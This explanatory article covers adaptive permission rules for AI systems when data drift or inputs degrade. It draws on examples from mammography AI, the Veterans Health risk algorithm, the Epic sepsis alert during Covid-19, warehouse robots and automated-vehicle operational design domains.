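# Adaptive permission rules for AI systems when data drift or inputs degrade

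## Permission rules, data drift and degraded inputs

An adaptive permission rule widens or narrows what an AI system may do on its own, depending on how good its data are at the time. Engineers use such rules, under various names, in road vehicles, aviation, medicine and industrial control, and lately in software agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. The rules exist because a company or regulator approves a system based on how well it performed on test data, and that approval makes sense only while the data it receives in use resemble the test data. Often they stop doing so, for example when a hospital replaces its scanners, a disease becomes rarer or mud covers a lens.

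A permission rule sets which actions a system may take without further approval, and under what conditions. The actions it allows at a given moment are the permitted set. Speed limits are a similar rule for human drivers. Sanef's *The different speed limits*, a guide from a motorway operator, says the limit for cars on French motorways is 130 km/h in normal conditions and 110 in rain or snow, and can drop to 50 in fog when visibility is under 50 metres. The same rule therefore gives different permitted sets in different weather. When rain starts, the speeds between 110 and 130 leave the set (a contraction), and when the rain stops they return (a restoration). The trigger is the weather, which anyone can check from outside the car. It does not depend on how confident drivers feel, whereas some rules for AI systems do use the system's confidence, meaning its own estimate of the probability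 that its output is correct.

*Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes a simple permission rule for software agents. Green actions, such as routing a support ticket, are reversible and low-impact, so the agent may take them on its own. It may also take yellow actions, such as scheduling a payment, within registered limits on the amount and the vendor, but beyond those limits it may only propose them. Red actions include writing to a live database. A further provision makes this otherwise fixed rule adaptive. When warning signals cross set thresholds, the system automatically drops to a lower level of autonomy until someone revalidates it.

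### Three kinds of drift

Data drift is a change over time in the statistical distribution of what a system receives, or in how its inputs relate to the correct outputs. Write X for the input and Y for the correct answer. P(X) is then how often each kind of input turns up, P(Y) is how often each answer is the correct one, and P(Y | X) is how likely each answer is for a given input. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, count as drift any change between two times in the joint distribution P(X, Y), which covers all three. The three quantities also hang together:

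P(Y) = Σₓ P(Y | X = x) · P(X = x)

So P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y | X) changes. In an example from the same paper, a factory makes two products in equal numbers, and 10% of each is defective. When the factory halves the defect rate of one product, P(Y | X) changes for that product and the overall defect rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, although the mix of products stays the same. The kinds of drift overlap, but they cause different problems, so it helps to consider them one at a time.

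A change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, can lower a model's overall accuracy even when the model and its accuracy on each kind of input stay the same. Suppose a vehicle's camera system identifies 98% of objects correctly in dry weather and 80% in rain, and that a tenth of the test drives took place in rain. Its accuracy in testing is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80%, or 96.2%. In a winter when it rains half the time, its accuracy drops to 89% because more of the driving is in rain.

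Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on British mammograms. It recalled 10.9% of women for further examination when the images came from a newer model of scanner, against 6.3% with an older model from the same manufacturer. The team then ran the system at two London screening services without affecting care. It would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women there, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers reset the threshold above which the system recommends a recall, and its rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The old threshold no longer suited the new data, even though the system had not become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cancers above healthy cases (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance),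 was 0.98 in both the old and new data. The scanners may not fully explain the shift, since the London images dated from 2023 and the data behind the original threshold from 2016, and the researchers saw the shift in the human readings too.

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries et al., 2023) reports that a software upgrade to the mammography equipment tripled the recall rate of a commercial AI system, with no change in patients or scanner model. Resetting the system's threshold cut the recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%.

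A change in P(Y) is easier to miss. For example, a test might catch 90% of ill patients and clear 90% of healthy ones. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, it raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so half of its alarms are right. If the disease later becomes rarer and only 20 in 1,000 are ill, it raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about 16% are right. Overall accuracy is 90% in both cases, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would miss that most alarms are now false.

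Something close to this happened at the US Veterans Health Administration, which uses an algorithm to flag the 10% of its patients at highest risk of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the unaltered original formula to records from 2016 to 2020. The share of patients who entered hospital or died within 90 days fell from 3.76% to 2.97% overall, and from 18.3% to 14.3% among those flagged. Overall accuracy, calculated by adding up the study's correct classifications, was 89.9% in both the first year and the last. The outcome rate was not the only thing that changed, because nineteen input variables, including office visits and hospital stays, also shifted over the period, mostly during the pandemic. But when the researchers rebuilt the model without the variables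 they suspected, the drift was no smaller.

The remaining kind of drift is a change in P(Y | X), where the correct answers change for the same inputs. Suppose a model flags a patient whenever a blood value exceeds 50, which is exactly how the medical guideline defines the disease. A committee then lowers the cut-off to 45, and 80 of every 1,000 patients have values in between. Accuracy drops from 100% to 92%, although the patients, the model and the permission rule are unchanged. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives a changed cut-off like this as an example of what it calls concept shift, and Webb and colleagues give the example of a change in tax law that alters which taxpayers count as compliant. A check that looks only at the inputs cannot detect this kind of drift, because P(X) has not changed.

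The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, which Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) wrote for an expert group at the British medicines regulator, calls the three kinds covariate drift, target drift and concept drift, and reserves "data drift" for the first two. The US Food and Drug Administration's glossary definition of data drift, as quoted in Akin Gump's *FDA Publishes Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, is narrower and covers only a change in the distribution of inputs. Sources also disagree about what counts as drift. Rotalinti and colleagues count a manufacturer's change to its own model's decision threshold as concept drift. Under Webb and colleagues' definitions nothing has drifted, because the correct answers have not changed, and it seems better to treat this as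 a change to the product. Rotalinti and colleagues are surely right that a fall in performance alone is not enough to tell which kind of drift caused it, because all three can produce the same fall.

### Degraded inputs

Data drift is a change across many inputs over time, so it cannot be seen in any single input. A degraded input is a single input that carries less or worse information than the inputs the system was tested on, such as a camera image washed out by low sun or a patient record with a missing laboratory value.

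Data drift and degraded inputs can each occur without the other. The images from the newer mammography machines were not defective, but the system still recalled far more women because of them. Conversely, if one in 200 test images was badly blurred and one in 200 images still is, the distribution has not changed, and a review of the month's data would find nothing wrong. Yet the blurred image a vehicle is processing now may hide a pedestrian, and an average accuracy of 96% does not show that the system has read that image correctly. When the cause of the degradation persists, such as a dirty lens that nobody cleans, degraded inputs accumulate and change P(X).

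*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) classifies sensor faults and fog as distribution shift, which makes sense for a catalogue of threats. Separating degraded inputs from drift matters more for a permission rule, because the two need different remedies. If a frame is degraded, the system should be cautious about actions based on that frame. Drift casts doubt on the approval itself, even for actions based on clear inputs.

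In their survey, they also caution against equating the unfamiliar with the dangerous. Some inputs unlike anything in the training data do no harm, and some familiar ones produce errors. For example, the best classifier they list for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was wrong on about 9% of test images drawn from the same source as its training images. Sharp, complete inputs can also be risky. One of their examples is a pedestrian detector trained only on summer images that then has to detect people in winter coats.

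### Reviewing afterwards and intervening in time

After-the-fact monitoring means reviewing logged results once the system has acted. The study of the Veterans algorithm is a thorough example, covering more than seven million people. It could compare each prediction with the patient's outcome, and it reported an increase of 18,288 false alarms. The Veterans Health Administration deployed the algorithm in January 2019, and the researchers analyzed the data between January 2023 and December 2024.

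Not every review takes so long, but some delay is unavoidable because a reviewer needs the correct answers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and the views of more than 200 practitioners in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found that correct answers from live use often arrive late, are expensive or never come. The participants had not settled how often a deployed system should be checked.

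A runtime monitor checks a system's inputs, outputs or state during operation and can change what happens next. Ferreira and colleagues describe safety monitors as components that check whether the system is violating specific safety properties and trigger a corrective action if it is. They stress that designers keep these monitors simple so that they rarely fail. The ability to intervene distinguishes a runtime monitor from a dashboard that only displays data for review, even one that updates every second.

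The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* gives the example of a medical system that stops issuing diagnoses if its confidence drops below 85% or its error rate exceeds 2%. Confidence is available at the moment of diagnosis, but the 85% threshold is meaningful only if the system is calibrated, so that it is right about 85% of the time when it reports 85% confidence. The error rate can be measured only after someone finds out what the patients actually had. A runtime monitor may therefore rely partly on after-the-fact review, which makes that information out of date by however long the review takes.

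### The whole loop

These pieces fit together in a loop that runs again for each new action, which in a moving machine can mean many times a second. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review by the head of a company called STATE16, writes the central step as a function:

ρ = G(a, s, C, e)

Here a is the action the AI model proposes, s is the current estimate of the state of the world, C is the set of constraints in force, and e is the evidence about whether that estimate is reliable, such as the health of the sensors or signs of drift. The result ρ is one of five decisions: authorize the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback, or escalate to a person. G is separate from the model because a model can give an unsafe action a high probability and present it fluently.

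In Or's example, a warehouse robot has orders to move to a certain pallet. Its operating envelope, the set of conditions approved for it, might list the aisles it may enter and its top speed. The model proposes to drive down an aisle at 1.2 metres per second. The input checks then find that something is blocking part of the robot's view, and that the distance it can reliably count as clear has shrunk to 0.8 metres. The model's confidence may still be high, because its map is out of date and shows an empty aisle.

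The permission rule turns these signals into a decision. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot travels 0.30 metres during the quarter of a second that its sensors and controls take to react, and another 0.45 metres while braking at 1.6 metres per second squared. With a safety margin of 0.20 metres, it needs 0.95 metres to stop but has only 0.8, so the proposed speed is outside the permitted set. The set still includes any speed up to about 1.04 metres per second. When the system's normal action is not permitted, it uses a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping or calling for a person.

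Without the check on inputs, a filter for harmful instructions passes the command because moving to a pallet isn't malicious. The low-level controller accepts the speed because the old map shows clear floor. In what Or calls a silent failure, no component crashes or reports a fault, and the robot drives into whatever is behind the obstruction.

Restoration is the return of actions to the permitted set after a fallback. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, treats it as a new decision that needs its own evidence. In the survey's example, a robot is carrying a mug towards a restricted area. The monitor blocks the movement, and the robot may set the mug down if there is a suitable surface within reach. Before proposing another action, the system must establish that the area is clear, the mug is stable and there is still a task to finish. Otherwise, it may need to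 ask for help or give up. The survey also warns, for every stage of the loop, that the permission and the fallback often depend on the same sensors, so one faulty sensor can invalidate both.

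## Whether fixed rules and later review are enough

Someone has to design, test and maintain every part of this loop, and each part can fail. A fixed rule avoids most of that work. It permits the same actions whatever the data look like, and people review the results later to see whether it still works. Hospitals run many of their prediction models roughly this way, and there are good reasons to do so.

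### The case for fixed rules

An engineer can check a fixed rule once, before anyone relies on it. Suppose the warehouse robot from the earlier example has a permanent cap of 0.5 metres per second and a sensor that detects obstacles half a metre ahead. With the same reaction time and brakes as before, it travels 0.13 metres while reacting and 0.08 while braking, so it stops in about 0.2 metres, well short of the obstacle. An adaptive rule with ten triggers, each on or off, can produce up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets of permitted actions. The engineer would have to check those sets and the switches between them, which might happen while the robot is turning with a full load.

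People can also predict what a system with a fixed rule will do. Warehouse staff soon learn how fast the capped robot goes and when it is safe to cross in front of it. If its speed depended on signals they could not see, it might move slowly in one aisle and quickly in the next. France's lower speed limit in rain avoids this problem only because drivers can see the rain.

Fixed rules are harder to manipulate than adaptive ones because they have no trigger to tamper with. If a warehouse robot speeds up when its confidence is high, an attacker who can inflate the confidence can make it drive too fast. If it stops whenever a camera is blurred, anyone can stop it by spraying paint on the lens. But fixed rules give only partial protection. Someone who knows that a software agent may pay invoices of up to €500 can split a €5,000 invoice into ten, and a rule that ignores input quality does not protect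 against falsified inputs.

Finally, a fixed rule adds no new component that can break. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (2026) describes faults in two health trials whose software updated its own rules for prompting participants. In the Oralytics trial, the algorithm worked correctly, but the program around it did not wait long enough to collect the backup schedules, so some participants received blank ones. In the MiWaves trial, the algorithm crashed during its daily update because a computer ran out of memory. The crash did little damage because the restarted system kept using its previous rules.

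Manufacturers of medical AI usually keep the model fixed as well as the rule. In Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* (2026), a Greek news report, Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden says that most AI-based medical devices stay locked after approval, and that every improvement requires retraining and validation. A change meant to improve accuracy can alter something else. Changing a permission rule carries the same risk, since a trigger that an engineer adds for fog may also fire in steam.

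### When the condition behind a rule changes

The check on the capped robot assumed that its brakes slow it by 1.6 metres per second squared, which is reasonable on dry concrete. Suppose a pipe leaks, the wheels slip and the brakes manage only 0.3. Braking from 0.5 metres per second now takes 0.42 metres, and the robot needs 0.54 metres in total to stop. Its sensor gives it only half a metre in which to stop, so it hits the obstacle while obeying its speed limit. The engineer's calculation was correct for a dry floor, but the rule does not account for changes in the floor's condition.

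Hospitals have many conditions that a fixed rule leaves out. Michigan's rule for one alert, for example, was to notify staff whenever a patient's risk score reached 6. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) gives a checklist of 14 kinds of change that can disrupt a clinical model, and a rule like Michigan's refers to none of them. Some are technical, such as a records software update that changes the definition of a variable. Others come from people's behaviour. Documented diagnoses of sepsis rose when insurers changed how they paid hospitals for it, and after a celebrity's diagnosis, patients may come for tests with few symptoms or none.

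Adding conditions to the rule helps only with problems its writers can foresee, and nobody writing an alert rule in 2019 was likely to plan for a coronavirus pandemic. It is more practical to monitor a quantity that many causes would disturb, such as the daily number of alerts, and let the permitted set depend on that. The checklist relies on people as well as measurements. Under it, clinicians should report when a model's output stops matching their judgment, and the hospital's AI committee should make such reports easy.

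### What delay costs

Later review should catch many of these failures, but errors accumulate until it does. Suppose a system makes 2,000 decisions a day and gets 2%, or 40, of them wrong. The data then change and the error rate rises to 6%, or 120 errors a day. If a review finds the problem after 40 days, the system has made 80 × 40 = 3,200 extra errors.

Now suppose a runtime monitor notices the change after two days, and from day 3 the rule withholds half the decisions and passes them to a person. If the errors are spread evenly, there are 80 extra errors a day for two days and 40 a day for the other 38:

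2 × 80 + 38 × 40 = 1,680

This roughly halves the extra errors, but the system withholds 38,000 decisions, 94% of which would have been right. The rule works better if it withholds the riskier half of the decisions. Suppose a new scanner produces half the images and four fifths of the extra errors. Withholding decisions on its images leaves 16 extra errors a day and lowers the total to 768, with the same 38,000 decisions withheld.

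Whether an adaptive rule is useful depends on how much worse an error is than a withheld decision. At an error rate of 6%, withholding 100 decisions prevents six errors, so it is worthwhile if an error is more than about 17 times as bad as a withheld decision. At 2%, an error would have to be more than 50 times as bad. This comparison has to count any mistakes by the person who takes over as part of the harm of withholding. If an error is 30 times as bad, the system should act at 2% and stop at 6%, which no fixed rule can do. If it is only ten times as bad, the system should act at both rates, and if it is 100 times as bad, the system should never have had permission. An adaptive rule is therefore useful only when an error is between about 17 and 50 times as bad as a withheld decision, because only then does the change in the data change the right decision.

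### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The alert came from the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic Systems and used by hundreds of US hospitals. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant to be the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* (2021), the hospital set its alert threshold at 6, and many others used 5 or 6. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, 94 of every 100 patients scoring exactly 6 would not develop sepsis in that time. The rule therefore depended on nurses having time for false alarms.

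Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital's AI committee, attribute the shutdown to spurious alerts during the Covid-19 pandemic. The model had learned from patients in whom fever was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. Covid-19 also causes fever, so the same temperature became weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis. This changed P(Y | X), and the influx of Covid-19 patients also changed P(X).

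Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the week of their first Covid-19 case, used an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first Covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
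|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while daily alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so their remaining patients were sicker on average, which can explain why a larger share set off the alert. But having fewer healthy patients cannot raise the total number of alerts, so the increase must have come from new patients or from existing patients getting worse.

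It is less clear that the additional alerts were wrong. The study did not measure accuracy, and many Covid-19 patients were dangerously ill. More than a quarter of those in hospital during the first wave later needed intensive care or died. The evidence that the alerts were spurious is the Michigan clinicians' account. Even accurate alerts could have been a problem, since nurses found the volume "untenable" and hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis.

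Nurses' complaints prompted the hospital to act. It paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10% for the eight weeks before the first case and reached 15% two weeks after it. A simple monitor of that share might therefore have warned Michigan at least a week earlier, although its own figures may have moved differently from the average.

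The pause also removed alerts for patients who had bacterial sepsis. How much those patients lost is uncertain because the model was already weak. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) gives a combined AUC of 0.65 across three studies of the model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Losing a good alert could do much more harm. After RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, introduced a different Epic alert at its 11 hospitals, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* (2026). Other changes over the same period may account for some of that drop.

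### How hospitals monitor such models now

Michigan later went back to the original model for its alerts, then moved to a new version in November 2024. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original at every site. But the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a single fixed threshold would work poorly at some hospitals. At these thresholds, 13% to 26% of the patients who set off an alert had sepsis.

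The new version has a small adaptive rule. On Epic's advice, hospitals ignore its scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because scores without one vary too much. Waiting can delay warnings. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria for sepsis before the model had produced a usable score, compared with 10% at Emory. More than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original model in August 2025.

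Models like these are now common. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 70% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict how inpatients' health would develop. In 2024, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, and 58% did so for all or most, according to a survey brief from ONC, the US government's health IT office. Two thirds made a dedicated committee responsible, often alongside other people. These figures are self-reported, and about half of the hospitals invited responded.

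The 79% probably includes a lot of occasional checking. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that most organizations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and that no off-the-shelf tools exist for tracking drift as it happens. It recommends that hospitals at least fix a schedule, choose the measures and set thresholds that trigger a formal re-evaluation. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that formal statistical tests should replace monitoring they describe as "manual, sporadic, and reactive". They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

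Radiology is further ahead than most fields, but even there most monitoring means reviewing small, hand-labelled samples after the fact, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026). In *State of the AI* (2026), a radiology group set up in 2019 to put algorithms into clinical use reports that it began monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024. Faster methods are at an early stage. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) reports a simulated trial at two sites of Britain's National Health Service, where software tracked the inputs, the AI's outputs and how often human readers agreed with those outputs, none of which requires waiting for patient outcomes.

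Waiting for outcomes does not always settle the matter anyway. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that doctors act on alerts, and if they prevent the illness, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of them would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat them early and prevent 30 cases. A reviewer then finds 20 cases among 100 alerts and concludes that 20% of the alerts were right, when the true figure is 50%. The correction they derive is

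P(D₀ | A) = P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

where A is an alert, D is illness in the records and D₀ is illness that would have occurred without the model. CE is the model's effect on the overall rate of illness, here −30/1,000. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.03/0.10, or 50%.

In one simulation study, when the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected share of alerts that were right came out about 65% too low, although the model had not changed. Correcting this figure requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, which depends on the untestable assumption that no hidden differences between treated and untreated patients distort the comparison. A hospital could instead withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients, which avoids this bias but may put those patients at risk. An adaptive rule that tightens permissions when the recorded error rate rises has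 the same weakness. It could withdraw an effective alert because successful treatment makes correct predictions look like errors.

### When fixed rules are enough

In the example with 2,000 decisions a day, the number of extra errors is 2,000 times the rise in the error rate times the number of days until someone notices. A fixed rule with later review works well when there are few extra errors or when they do little harm.

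When performance declines slowly, fewer extra errors build up before a review. If the error rate had risen steadily from 2% to 6% over 400 days, a review after 40 days would have found it at 2.4%, with about 160 extra errors instead of 3,200. Some clinical drift is this slow. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) tested a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on the earlier patients. An annual review could keep up with that, but at the 24 hospitals the share of patients with an alert more than doubled in three weeks. Slow drift is also harder to notice, so someone has to compare the results with the original test results, not just with last month's.

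Review catches a rise in errors sooner when outcome data arrive quickly and are easy to collect. When a software agent sends a support ticket to the wrong department, the department usually sends it back the same day. If staff check 100 decisions a day and the error rate rises from 2% to 6%, they will find about six errors a day instead of two, and should notice the change within several days. A three-day delay would mean 240 extra errors. For the Veterans algorithm, by contrast, fully checking any prediction takes about three months.

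Neither slow change nor a quick review prevents the first error, so it matters whether errors can be reversed. A misrouted ticket can go to the right department an hour later, but a missed case of sepsis may be fatal. A nurse can dismiss one false alert in seconds, but a later correction won't recover the time spent on hundreds of them. The Norwegian Directorate of Health advises hospitals to monitor more autonomous AI systems more extensively, which makes sense because nobody may be there to catch an error before it takes effect.

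Where errors are irreversible, a fixed rule needs wide margins. With a cap of 0.2 metres per second, the warehouse robot stops within 0.12 metres even on the wet floor, and it needs no monitor for leaks. But every trip takes two and a half times as long, even when the floor is dry. That may be acceptable for a robot that makes a few short trips a day, but for one that moves pallets around the clock, the lost time could easily justify adding and testing a wet-floor sensor.

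## Writing down the conditions a system is approved for

The warehouse robot hit an obstacle on the wet floor because its speed rule was safe only on dry concrete but didn't include that condition. Such conditions should be recorded in an operating envelope. Makers of automated road vehicles have developed this practice furthest, and they call the envelope the operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from SAE J3016, a driving automation vocabulary published by the engineering society SAE International. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", such as weather, location, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

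That definition names kinds of condition without explaining how to write them down. Shakeri (2024) objects in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* that the definition leaves the terms "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, so two engineering teams can read the same envelope differently. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, helps by giving teams a shared list of attributes to choose from. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard's top-level categories as scenery, environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as traffic.

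### A sample specification

Shakeri starts from the operational domain, which is everything a vehicle might meet in the world, whether or not it can cope. If the relevant attributes can take values in the sets D₁ to Dₙ, the operational domain is every combination of those values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The ODD is the part of it that satisfies a written specification:

ODD = {x ∈ OD : Spec(x) is true}

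With three road types, and pedestrians either present or absent, the operational domain has six elements. A system approved only for motorways without pedestrians has an ODD of one element. To monitor the envelope while driving, the vehicle measures the current values and checks whether they satisfy Spec.

In Shakeri's grammar, each statement compares one attribute with a value, and "and" and "not" join the statements together. That is enough to write an envelope for an imaginary robotaxi:

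| Attribute | Allowed values | How the vehicle checks |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Mapped roads with a limit of 60 km/h or less | Map and satellite positioning |
| Rain | At most 5 mm per hour | Rain sensor |
| Visibility | At least 100 m | Cameras |
| Excluded combination | Darkness with more than 2 mm of rain per hour | Light and rain sensors |
| Excluded combination | Pedestrians on roads with a limit above 50 km/h | Cameras and map |

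Written as a formula, with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the first four lines are:

(mapped) ∧ (limit ≤ 60) ∧ (rain ≤ 5) ∧ (visibility ≥ 100) ∧ ¬(dark ∧ rain > 2)

In the sample, darkness matters only once rain passes 2 mm per hour. On a dark evening with 4 mm per hour, the robotaxi is therefore outside its envelope even though every attribute is within its own range. The cameras may cope with darkness and with rain but not with headlights reflected off a wet road. A plain list of ranges would miss this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, records a proposal to address this in guidance for the new UN rules on automated driving. The guidance would make clear that dependencies exist between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes themselves.

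Formulas also expose loose wording. Shakeri's example allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h in words but requires less than 60 in symbols, so the two versions differ at exactly 60. That difference is harmless, but an envelope that allowed "light rain" would leave much more room for argument.

The sample still lacks a time limit, so it is unclear whether the robotaxi should stop if rain reaches 6 mm per hour for only three seconds. Brettin and colleagues read SAE J3016 as letting a system run briefly outside its ODD after a rapid change, such as sudden bad weather or obscured lane lines. ISO 34503 requires a vehicle at the edge of its ODD to either hand over to a person who is ready to drive or begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is meant to bring it to a stable stop. Shakeri leaves how long a statement may stay false to future work, so for now each manufacturer has to decide.

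### When part of the vehicle fails

The sample envelope describes the world around a vehicle in good working order. *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell's thesis at the University of Waterloo, proposes changing the envelope during the drive to match what the vehicle can still do. Colwell and four co-authors also presented the idea in a 2018 conference paper, which calls the smaller envelope a restricted operational domain. In their example, a sensor failure shortens the distance at which the vehicle can detect things.

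To put numbers on it, let the robotaxi normally detect obstacles 60 metres ahead. It takes half a second to react, brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road and has to stop 5 metres short. At a speed of v metres per second it therefore needs

0.5v + v²/8 + 5

metres. At 60 km/h that comes to 48 metres, which is within range. Now a laser scanner fails. First, the vehicle has to notice the fault, which is a hard problem in itself. Next, it works out what it has left, and here the remaining sensors detect obstacles only 30 metres ahead. Putting 30 metres into the formula gives a top speed of about 44 km/h. Finally, a smaller envelope takes effect, perhaps one limited to roads with a speed limit of 40, so that the robotaxi does not hold up faster traffic.

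The vehicle's response then depends on where it is. It can finish the trip on a 30 km/h street, but on a 60 km/h road it is already outside its new envelope, so it must slow down at once and either turn onto a slower road or stop. With a single fixed envelope, the vehicle would either stop in both cases or carry on in both.

Colwell built a proof of concept for the university's research vehicle. It shows that the design is workable, but not how much safer it makes a car. The middle step is probably the weakest, because it needs a reliable figure for how much each fault reduces the system's capability. That is easy to estimate when a scanner has failed completely, but harder when it only misses dark objects beyond 20 metres. Two partial faults together may also reduce capability by more than the sum of their separate effects.

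The smaller envelope also affects which parts a manufacturer has to install. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, treat the policy after a fault as a design choice with three options: continue as normal, drive in a degraded way, or only carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. A car that must finish its trip after a scanner breaks needs more backup sensors than one that only has to stop. They tried this on an invented vehicle with illustrative safety thresholds. Removing parts offered little benefit, but moving and merging functions produced a design that met the thresholds at a 5.55% lower lifetime cost. The percentage is weak evidence about real cars, but it seems right that engineers should decide what the vehicle must still do after a fault before they choose the hardware.

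### Dividing the envelope into small domains

Brettin and colleagues summarize a proposal by Philip Koopman and colleagues to divide the ODD into many small ones, called µ-ODDs. One might cover long stretches at 50 km/h on a dry road, and another might cover slower, more careful driving on icy roads. The permitted set changes when the vehicle moves from one µ-ODD to another, even if the vehicle is working perfectly.

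Small domains offer some protection against drift. The camera system in the first section was much less accurate in rain, so its overall accuracy fell in a wet winter, and an approval based on the overall figure would no longer have held. If the manufacturer had sought separate approvals for dry and wet roads, the accuracy within each domain would have stayed the same. The system might also have failed to get approval for wet roads, which would have revealed the weakness earlier. But dividing the envelope helps only when the change is in how often each domain occurs. If a city repaints its lane markings in a colour that the system reads poorly, accuracy on dry roads falls and the approval for them becomes doubtful, even though the system is still operating within that domain.

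Dividing the approved conditions into small domains also increases the total testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one trip in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 trips in a row without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Testing twenty small domains to the same standard takes about 60,000 trips. Rare domains, such as ice at night, will take longest to test and are often where evidence matters most. A company could accept weaker evidence there and compensate with a lower speed limit, but it would have to justify doing so.

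### Driving only where the fallback works

An envelope can also depend on what the vehicle could do if everything else failed. Brettin and colleagues analyze this for cars that call on a remote driver. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site that it cannot handle, and a remote driver steers it through until the mobile connection drops halfway. The remote driver has lost control, and the automated system is outside its ODD, so nobody has shown that it can stop safely there. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. In an earlier simulation, several of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line on an urban road, with another car following, could count as unsafe.

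Better networks would not remove the problem, since the connection depends on phone masts and other people's traffic, which the carmaker does not control. They propose instead a separate onboard system whose only job is the minimal risk manoeuvre, and they limit the envelope to places where that system works. In set notation:

allowed domain = (where something can drive) ∩ (where the fallback can stop safely)

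If the fallback system can stop safely among road workers only from 20 km/h or less, the remote driver may not exceed 20 km/h through the site, however good the connection is. This limit applies from the start, when every part is working, unlike Colwell's restriction, which takes effect after something breaks.

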